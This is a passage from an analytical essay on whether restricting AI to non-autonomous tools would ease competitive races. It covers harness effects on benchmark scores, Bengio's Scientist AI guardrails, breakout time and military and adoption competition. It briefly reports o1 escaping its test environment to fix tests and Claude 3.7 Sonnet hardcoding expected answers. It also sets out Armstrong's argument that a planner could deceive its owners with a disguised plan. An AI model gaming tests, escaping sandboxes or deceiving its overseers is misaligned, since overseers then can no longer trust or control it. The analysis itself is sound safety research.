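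*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers want. Its examples include o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Nobody had requested these steps, but developers had already trained both models to work through hard problems, so the examples are weak evidence about a system that has only learned to predict. They do suggest that a company could give a permitted tool much of what an agent needs by training it on long mathematics or programming problems.

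### The same model in different harnesses

Testers, who often call a scaffold a harness, have measured how much changing the harness affects the same model's performance. The clearest results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises the older history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

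OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the organisation behind the benchmark has since found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Astra's scores depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed it:

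| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best results, reached at different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better harness also cost less at every effort level, because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, any developer can use the features involved, and Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

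Astra is an agent in both harnesses, with a poor memory in one and a good memory in the other. In each, it chooses a move, software carries it out, and the result comes back without anyone approving it. The gap therefore doesn't show the difference between a tool and an agent. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summarised histories, so the Provider Adapter restores conditions that Astra had already learned to use. A model without that training might gain much less. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize doesn't describe the result as proof of AGI.

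The model matters as well as the harness, and neither can fully replace the other. The Next Web notes that on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so changing only the model added 55 points. Changing the harness added more than that at the none, low and medium effort levels (61, 80 and 60 points), but less at every other level.

The results show that an inspector who tests a model in one harness may badly underestimate what it can do in another. An owner could also greatly improve an existing agent without training a new model. The more capable models can write parts of their own scaffold. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during testing, the model wrote programs to find its way through a maze game, handle combat and moving guards, and check its predictions against what happened.

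### Using tools to build agents

Training a new agent involves writing code, creating practice tasks, running experiments and interpreting the results. Tools can help with all of these steps while a person approves each one. A tool can suggest the next experiment, or write a thousand programming exercises along with tests that check the answers.

AI companies report that their systems already do a large share of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% estimate.

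All these figures are self-reported, and Nolan (2026) observed in *Fortune* that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the June account. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that Anthropic acknowledges this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The extra code may be needlessly long, or may do things nobody would have bothered with before.

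The more serious problem with applying these figures to a tool limit is that they describe agents. *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Engineers who only had suggestions produced about as much as before, which is some evidence that tools would speed up the building of agents much less than the 80% figure implies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models of 2024 were also worse at programming, and a 2026 model that only made suggestions might help far more.

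### A planner that recommends becoming an agent

So far, people have made the decision to turn a tool into an agent. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that the tool itself might recommend it. Suppose someone asks a planning system for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the system, which may be the smartest one its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the system into an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the system gets smarter.

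A tool's plan could turn the tool into an agent without saying so explicitly. The plan could be a long list of sensible steps that happens to end with somebody copying the system's software into an agent. Or it could lead people to consult the system so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the system acts through them.

A commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent "already is an agent by definition". Armstrong replied that the system could be ranking plans by quality, as a tool does, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. Armstrong is right by Karnofsky's definition, since the system only displays the plan. The objection has more force against a stronger claim in the same post, that the tool might be motivated to mislead its owner about the plan. Such a motive looks like a goal, which a tool isn't supposed to have.

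Another commenter thought deception would be pointless, because a system that wanted more freedom to cure cancer could just recommend removing its restrictions. Armstrong answered with an example of two plans that both give the system resources and make it an agent. One is described honestly, and the other is described as a way to give everyone a hug and a pony. If the system ranks plans by their chance of success when people try to carry them out, the honest plan scores badly because somebody will object and stop it. The system then recommends the disguised plan, deceiving people without having intended to.

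Whether Armstrong's argument applies to a tool depends on what the tool scores. A route planner scores only the route, so a driver's likely reaction to the description doesn't affect its choice. One commenter used Google Maps to argue that people already give tools limited goals. Others replied that Google's engineers had set those limits by hand, and that doing the same for a very general planner is the hard part. The argument therefore applies best to general planners with open-ended goals and much less to ordinary tools.

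Under competition, even a tool that gives accurate answers can be turned into an agent. If a government asks how to overtake its rival, the accurate answer may be to let the system act on its own. The government already wants to get ahead, so nobody needs to trick it into taking that advice.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is the most developed attempt to build a highly capable system that isn't an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is designed to have no goals, and it can act only by reporting probabilities. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions.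 If several theories fit, the system averages their predictions instead of picking one.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor more formally. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from developing goals. Most of the training data takes the form "someone claimed X" instead of "X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write, including their wishes and lies, without imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

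They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Predictors with similar scores on the training objective form a band. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. R may be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and C may be modest because training contains no signal favouring harmful outcomes. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity in a large system.

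When Bengio and colleagues proposed their non-autonomous design in 2025, they warned that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers with external software, and feeding new observations back in. A more direct method is to ask how likely each action is to succeed and take the most likely one.

In the 2026 design, a guardrail would restrain such a loop. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the action, and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a threshold α. Suppose a company wants to release a software update by Friday, and the predictor gives these invented estimates:

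| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Excess log-odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 95% | 4% | 3.7 |
| Test it overnight, then release it | 90% | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0.1% | 0 |

With α = 1, the loop tests the update overnight. If someone raises α to 4 or removes the guardrail, the loop releases the update at once. The predictor gives the same honest answers in all three cases, so the reckless release is due entirely to a few lines of code around it.

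Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio founded, lists this among the paper's exclusions, along with deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) has the predictor supervise an agent instead. If the agent proposed deploying a software patch, for example, the predictor would forecast the consequences.

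Bengio no longer aims only for AI without agency. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours raised the old criticism that people could too easily turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio replied that he planned to do roughly that while preserving its safety guarantees. He worries that an agent trained separately from the guardrail might find actions on which the guardrail gives wrong answers, so he would train both as a single network and keep the agent away from questions where the guardrail's answers are uncertain. He also acknowledged that somebody could remove the guardrail.

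Turning a tool into a safe agent could offer a different way out of a race. Bengio thinks companies take excessive risks because they don't know how to stay competitive while being strongly assured of safety. If a safe agent performed as well as any other, the trade-off between safety and capability in the race models would disappear, and companies could be careful without falling behind. But the agentic version exists only as a research plan. Even using the predictor just to monitor other agents would roughly double the computing required, so a company in a hurry might do without it.

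### Systems that are hard to convert

Narrow systems are hard to turn into useful agents. Running AlphaGo in a loop produces more games of Go, and doing the same with a protein-structure predictor produces more predicted structures. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' abilities are limited enough, although several such agents might collude. A general language model could also direct several narrow systems, each supplying a skill that the model lacks. Restricting every component to one job therefore gives little protection if one of them is a general planner.

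A predictor that has never learned to act can rate a plan it is given, but using it to find a good plan may require far too many queries. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans to rate. A model trained on long tasks considers only a few promising ones. People could use the predictor's ratings to train such a model, but that would take a new round of training, not just a few hours of programming.

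More elaborate scaffolds don't always help either. When ARC Prize (2026) announced the winners of a milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, it noted that one winning entry had scored best with all its extra scaffolding switched off. Together with the failures of 2023, this suggests that the model usually determines how well the agent performs, and that a scaffold mostly draws on abilities a capable model already has.

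### Breakout time

The effect of turning tools into agents on a race depends on breakout time, the time an actor with only tools would need to field competitive agents. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A company limited to narrow tools might need years. A company with a general model trained on long problems would need to write a scaffold and perhaps do some further training. A company that already sold agents before the restriction began, as the leading companies now do, could switch them back on within days unless it had destroyed the trained models.

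Suppose two states keep a mutual limit until one secretly starts building agents. If its rival notices after some delay and immediately does the same, then

cheater's head start = delay + rival's breakout time − cheater's breakout time.

With a delay of three months, the equation gives these results:

| Cheater's breakout time | Rival's breakout time | Warning before the first agents | Cheater's head start |
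|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | None | 3 months |
| 2 months | 12 months | None | 13 months |

This is an illustration, not a published model. If both states can break out equally fast, a shorter breakout time doesn't lengthen the head start, but it removes the months in which the rival could have protested, negotiated or threatened. A state gets the largest head start when it can break out much faster than its rival. Each state therefore has a reason to stay as close to the limit as the rules allow, with general models, spare chips and a scaffold ready to run. The two could then compete over breakout time while both obey the limit.

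Tools would shorten some parts of the breakout time but not others. A project might need three months of programming, six of training and three of safety testing. If tools made the programming eight times faster, the project would take a little over nine months instead of twelve. Skipping the tests would save another three months, more than the tools did. Once a breakout began, the states would have a strong incentive to make the cuts to safety testing that the limit was supposed to prevent.

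The agents might also be more dangerous than those of 2026, because they could draw on several more years of progress in forecasting, planning and programming tools. People would also have had less practice at controlling weaker agents. That is an argument for letting agents develop early, while their mistakes are still small. But a limit gives safety research time to catch up, and if the Scientist AI programme succeeds, the tools available by then would include better guardrails.

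A short breakout time mostly helps a state that limits itself to tools when its rivals already have agents. There is no mutual agreement to destabilise, and the state loses less by waiting if it knows it could catch up in two months instead of twelve. The same general models and idle chips that make a mutual limit fragile would make a unilateral one less risky to try.

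## Military and strategic competition that tools alone would sustain

Even if every state complied with a limit to non-autonomous tools, each would still want better tools than its rivals. Armies would want them for finding targets, companies for cutting costs, and governments for selling abroad. The limit could therefore end the race to build autonomous AI while military, commercial and export competition continued.

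### Five contests over AI

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), describes national competition over AI as five related races. Jackson takes them from earlier writers, including Kahl and Mitre, who explained the scheme in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (July 2025). These writers use "race" for almost any contest between states, even when nobody has to give up safety.

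Neither paper covers restricting AI to non-autonomous tools, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each contest works. The inference assumes that every serious rival follows the restriction.

| Race | What states compete for | Likely effect of a mutual tool limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Building AGI first | Eases it |
| Economic adoption | Using AI throughout the economy | Mostly leaves it, with smaller gains |
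| Global ecosystem | Supplying other countries with AI, chips and data centres | Leaves it, and may intensify it |
| Military and intelligence adoption | Turning AI into military power | Leaves it, and may intensify it |
| Race to the bottom | Nothing: states try to avoid a disaster caused by haste | Eases the danger of losing control, but not most misuse |

If rivals agreed to build only non-autonomous tools, the technology race would no longer have an end point. They would still want the best permitted model, and the contest would probably stay close, since Kahl and Mitre put China's top models only months behind American ones in 2025.

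Economic adoption would change less, especially in manufacturing. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, and some of its "dark factories" run around the clock without workers. A robot that repeats one job is narrow, so a tool limit would not restrict it. The limit would affect offices more, because general agents could take over whole jobs there.

Competition to supply other countries with AI might get fiercer. Kahl and Mitre report that China offers developing countries subsidised systems that are "good enough", while American companies concentrate on wealthy customers. If a limit capped the capability of every product, sales would depend more on price and subsidies. Military adoption could also intensify as governments moved money and engineers from AGI projects to military tools.

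Kahl and Mitre list several dangers in the race to the bottom: misuse by rogue states or non-state groups, accidental military escalation, and loss of control over a superintelligent system. Restricting AI to tools is aimed at loss of control. It would do much less about misuse, because a person who wants to cause harm supplies the goal and needs only information from the machine.

Kahl and Mitre judge that the United States may have a narrow lead in the race for AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other four races. American officials might therefore reject a mutual tool limit, since it would end the one race their country may be leading. A state that adopted the limit alone would be even worse off, because it would remain in all five races with weaker AI than its rivals.

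States would also keep competing for the resources needed to build AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how states might compete for chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff. A shortage of any one of these limits the use of the rest, so a state with plenty of chips may be unable to power them. A rival can also attack the supply, and the paper cites Iran's use of drones against data centres. Clancy and Naugle assume that the AI consists of agents, which they say need far more electricity and cooling than earlier systems. A world limited to tools might therefore build data centres more slowly. But tools run on the same chips as agents, so each state would still have reason to fear its rival's new data centres in case the limit broke down.

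#### A longer wait before AGI

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the race between the United States and China to build AGI into four phases: both are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. A tools-only limit that held would keep both countries out of the phases in which only one has AGI or is close to it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists, contains opposing views on whether that would make war less likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. On her account, a tool limit might make matters worse by prolonging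 this period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

Kreps's objection is strongest against a limit that nobody can check. She worries about uncertainty, which good inspections could reduce by showing each state what the other had built. Without inspections, two states with general models and spare chips could remain for decades in the period she fears most.

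### Tools that shift power without acting

States have a stronger incentive to race for a tool when a small lead in it could decide a conflict than when that lead would only improve their position over time. Three military or dual-use tools show how much this incentive varies.

#### Decision support for targeting and intelligence

Armed forces collect more images and intercepted messages than analysts can study. A decision-support tool searches this material, marks likely targets and suggests ways to attack them. An officer then decides what to do.

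In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for military targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a "network of AI agents" that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. If a person does make every such decision, the network works as a targeting tool, even though Stanley calls its parts agents.

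In this invented example, an army is hunting a mobile missile launcher that moves once an hour:

| Step | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find the launcher in new images | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Choose a weapon and a route | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| An officer checks and approves | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The missile flies to the target | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 95 minutes | 32 minutes |

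The tool lets the army hit launchers that would otherwise have moved before the missile arrived, even though the software never fires anything and the officer takes as long to decide as before.

An army that uses AI software to find enemy launchers in images usually gains an advantage gradually. It also needs satellites or drones to take the images, enough missiles to use on what it finds, and officers who have practised with the software. The enemy can respond by moving its launchers every 20 minutes or building decoys.

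The exception would be a tool that could find all of a rival's nuclear missiles and submarines at once. A state with this tool might destroy them before the rival could retaliate, so even a brief lead would be decisive. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that not even AGI would make such an attack reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomize its movements, disconnect critical systems from outside networks and add other ways to deliver its warheads. If he is right about AGI, tools are even less likely to succeed.

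But a government might not believe that its weapons are safe from attack. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders think a technology can do, and Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it expected to lose its deterrent. Better targeting tools could therefore cause a dangerous race even if they gave only a modest advantage.

#### Software that finds vulnerabilities

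A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner didn't intend. A tool can search a copy of the program for such flaws without touching anyone else's computer. Its operators then decide whether to repair the flaws, report them to the program's maker, or keep them secret for use against an enemy.

The advantage of knowing secret flaws in a rival's software can disappear quickly. Suppose a state knows of 100 such flaws. The rival then acquires a tool as good as the first state's, and finds and repairs 80 of them within three months. The first state is left with 20. It could have used the other 80 only before they were repaired, which gives it a reason to attack early. The rival has a reason to get the tool to its own programmers quickly, perhaps before anyone has tested it or secured it against theft.

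Finding flaws in computer systems is often faster than repairing them, so better tools may favour attackers for some time. But human operators can run only a limited number of intrusions at once. With autonomous agents, a state could attack thousands of organisations simultaneously, and a lead of a few weeks might matter much more. If rival states all restricted themselves to AI tools, a lead in cyber operations would therefore be less decisive, but they would still have reasons to hurry.

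#### Biological design tools

A biological design tool suggests molecules or genetic sequences with properties that a researcher wants. Such tools can help people develop medicines, vaccines or weapons. In each case, somebody still has to make the substance in a laboratory and test whether it works.

For a powerful state, the military advantage of a better tool for designing biological weapons looks gradual at best. Such a weapon can spread back to the country that used it, and an enemy with nuclear weapons could still retaliate. The tool therefore gives one great power little reason to think it could dominate another.

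The larger danger is that AI could enable more people to cause a disaster. Fearon thinks the main threat to national security from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups develop weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. Brundage expects AI to lower the barriers to biological weapons and cyber warfare. These dangers don't require the AI to act alone. Restricting AI to tools would leave companies free to compete over how capable and widely available their design tools were, and a company that neglected safeguards would put people in every country at risk.

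States might also compete because they fear each other's research. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A government that sees its rival build better tools for vaccine research may be unable to rule out that the rival has a weapons programme, and may start one of its own.

### Why armed forces want their tools to act

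Soldiers have practical reasons to let a tool act on its own, even if they began with no intention of giving up control.

The first is speed. The person accounts for more of the delay as the software improves, as in Gwern's trading example. In the launcher example, the officer's share of the total time rose from 11% to 31%. If the launcher moved every 25 minutes, the army could catch it only by shortening the approval, using a faster missile or removing the officer.

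Radio jamming can prevent a person from approving a drone's attack, because the drone must send a picture and receive an answer. A jammed drone must either abandon the attack or continue without approval, so an army that relies on approval can lose its drones just when the fighting is hardest. Both sides in Ukraine have avoided jamming without autonomy by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits a drone's range and can break.

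Armies may also have too few people to make every decision. A thousand drones that each needed a three-minute decision once an hour would keep 50 operators busy. If all the drones found a target within the same ten minutes, the army would need 300. The Pentagon has a similar shortage in its office work. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that its classification system has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and that hundreds of officials have the authority to classify documents. If 500 of them each read 200 pages a day, they would need 1,400 working days to finish. In October 2026 the deputy secretary ordered a pilot of AI tools to help.

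All these pressures are stronger when a rival has already given its systems more autonomy. A mutual limit would weaken the argument from speed, since neither side would face an enemy that decided in seconds, but it would do nothing about jamming and little about staff shortages.

A tool limit might not stop this drift towards autonomy. A drone that recognises tanks and attacks them without approval is autonomous but narrow, and Tegmark counts today's military AI as a tool. Under most versions of the proposal, states could comply with the limit and still compete to build autonomous weapons, unless they agreed on separate rules for those weapons.

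#### Whether people still make the decision

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has time to assess the system's recommendation. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

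An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the same officer can approve three. A commander who wanted proper reviews at the faster rate would need 60 times as many officers. The interviews show how a system can officially count as a tool while the software in effect chooses the targets. They cover one army in one war, and the army disputes them, so they don't establish how often approval becomes a formality.

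The United States is planning for people to play a smaller part. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV, the old arrangement was one "in which a human initiates actions", while the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. By the definitions used here, that is a change from tools to agents, because a person can still interrupt an action but no longer has to approve it first. The planners wrote that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI might require "completely autonomous systems". They also warned of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and said clear ethical guidelines were needed, but didn't provide any.

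A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine describes future systems, so both accounts can be true.

### US policy and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires officials to review autonomous weapons to check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A presidential memorandum issued in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish-language version of the Bloomberg report. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warns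 that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the existing definitions.

The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the army plans to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance, supply boats and systems for firing on targets, with delivery by the 2028 fiscal year. The president can create the command but must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Two months after Hegseth proposed the command, the project's leaders issued a memo setting near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines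 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The United Nations talks have moved much more slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Before a week-long conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

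The conference ended on 21 November without that commitment. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes a compromise in which countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but haven't promised to make it binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

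Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. Tegmark, whose proposal for tool AI depends on states agreeing to such limits, complained that they had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

The talks suggest that a mutual tool limit would be hard to agree, but the comparison isn't exact. Under the consensus rule, a single country can block an agreement the rest support, whereas the United States and China could adopt a tool limit between themselves. Governments also have less reason to give up autonomous weapons they expect to control than an AGI they fear might escape. But the countries opposing an agreement in the talks include military powers with active weapons programmes, and a tool limit without such states would be unilateral.

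### Competition over adoption

Some scholars think the competition that would remain if AI were limited to tools is much less dangerous than a race to AGI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for this view in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). Ding thinks the competition will be more like a marathon, in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies, a process he calls diffusion. National security officials instead imagine a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within a few years.

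#### What happened with electricity

The argument draws on the history of general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and depend on other inventions. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies how one such technology, electricity, changed warfare.

Engineers developed the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Armed forces then spent decades finding uses for electricity in searchlights, radio, submarine engines and systems for aiming guns. Factories were also slow to benefit, since replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy at first. The main gains came after factories reorganised their machinery so that each machine had its own motor, and the resulting industrial growth also increased what countries could produce for war.

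Ding and Dafoe conclude that the military effects of technologies like electricity are broad and slow, and favour countries whose civilian industry is strong in them. Early use of a single invention didn't guarantee an advantage. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it lacked the industry to exploit electricity as widely as Britain did. Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

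Ding sees the same pattern in earlier industrial history. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says Britain industrialised faster than its rivals because machine-making and mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy. He thinks people give too much credit to the fast-growing cotton industry.

If AI follows this pattern, a state that gets a better tool six months late loses little, because it still has years to train people and reorganise its industries. A rival's early success wouldn't settle the outcome, so decisiveness, in the terms of the race models, would be low. CNAS (2025) similarly argued that the country with the most advanced models won't necessarily gain the greatest economic and military advantages.

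But an advantage that builds slowly can still be large. Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that countries which fall behind in a general-purpose technology inevitably catch up, and they give the example of a gap that lasted for decades. A government that feared permanent inferiority would have reason to hurry at the start.

Electricity may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted. AI tools can already help people write software and redesign their work to make use of AI, whereas electricity couldn't help people adopt it. Companies can also download a new model in a few hours, but they still have to change their machinery, contracts and habits, and the history suggests that these changes take the longest.

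Ding's argument is more convincing in a world limited to tools than in the present one. Today, someone who fully accepts his account of diffusion can still worry that AGI will be a sudden exception. If a mutual tool limit held, it would rule out that exception and leave adoption as the main contest.

#### China's policy of applying AI across industry

China seems closer than the United States to the approach Ding recommends. In 2025 its government launched the AI+ initiative, which sets goals for using AI widely across the economy. According to Jackson, the initiative also calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and China's 15th Five-Year Plan discusses managing the risks of AI systems throughout their use. He notes that neither document presents good risk management as a way to get ahead of other countries.

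*The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says China is running "a different kind of race" while the United States pursues AGI. According to a similar assessment in War on the Rocks, a defence website, Chinese policymakers worry much more about near-term adoption than about AGI, and few Chinese organisations act as if they are racing towards it, though the AI company DeepSeek is an important exception. Chinese technologists have a reason to stay quiet about AGI, since they understand that the Communist Party sees it as a possible threat to political stability.

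China might therefore give up less than the United States under a mutual tool limit, because the limit would leave most of China's policy intact. China might accept a limit for that reason, but the same reason could lead Americans to suspect that it favoured China, particularly if they share Kahl and Mitre's view that the United States is stronger in the race for AGI than in adoption.

It is unclear how good China is at adoption. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by its ability to spread technology. A plan to use AI everywhere also doesn't rule out agents. Chinese companies might want them for the same reasons as American ones, and their government could decide that adoption requires them.

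#### How adoption can reward haste

Adoption has no finish line, but each month of delay still has a cost. Suppose a company or an army could test a new tool for m months before using it. Skipping the tests pays if

m × b > r × k × L,

where b is the benefit from using the tool for a month, r is how much the tests would reduce the chance of a serious accident, L is the damage from such an accident, and k is the share of the damage that the adopter would bear.

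Suppose tests delay adoption by three months, adoption brings a benefit of 10 a month, and the tests reduce the risk of damage worth 1,000 by five percentage points. Skipping the tests gains the adopter 30 but adds 50 to the expected damage. An adopter that bore all the damage would run the tests, but one that bore less than 60% of it would skip them, even though they are worthwhile for everyone together.

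This inequality is only an illustration, and it doesn't include a rival. Competition can raise b, for example if early adopters win customers who rarely switch, or if an army's bases are open to attack until the tool is ready. Even then, saving three months gains only three months of benefits, whereas in a race for a decisive prize it might win the whole prize. The temptation to skip any one test should therefore usually be smaller in a contest over adoption.

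However, the temptation to hurry adoption recurs, so even a small annual risk adds up. If hurried adoption carried a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident over 20 years would be about 33%. People would survive most such accidents and could learn from them, which they might not be able to do after losing control of a superintelligence.

Jackson thinks caution can be a competitive advantage. He distinguishes the benefits of AI from the net benefits after accidents, misuse and disruption. In his illustration, a runner-up starts using advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower costs from such incidents, and eventually overtakes the winner.

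How soon the runner-up catches up depends on how much damage the incidents do. Suppose both countries get benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up starts two years late but loses 5% less to incidents. If the winner loses 90 a year, it keeps 10 and the runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up's total catches up after about six and a half years. If the winner loses only 50 a year, catching up takes 42 years. Jackson gives no such figures, but in this example his argument works best when AI does a great deal of damage, because otherwise the winner stays ahead for a long time.

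The argument also depends on who is harmed. Jackson says the incidents so far have done modest harm, mostly to the people and organisations that caused them. In his worse scenarios, damage spreads between companies and across borders, and a careless country's mistakes harm a careful one. Caution would then bring less advantage just when it mattered most to everyone. A tool limit would prevent some of the incidents he lists, such as agents that wiped a company's code, but not others, such as security breaches that happened after people followed an AI tool's instructions.

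Recent behaviour suggests that adopters feel pressure to hurry. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI, in which almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately but only one in five said they had a mature system for governing those agents. The Pentagon's model for Project Agincourt ties investment to results. Its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That rewards weapons that work, which can include reliable ones, but it is dangerous to discover during combat that a system isn't ready.

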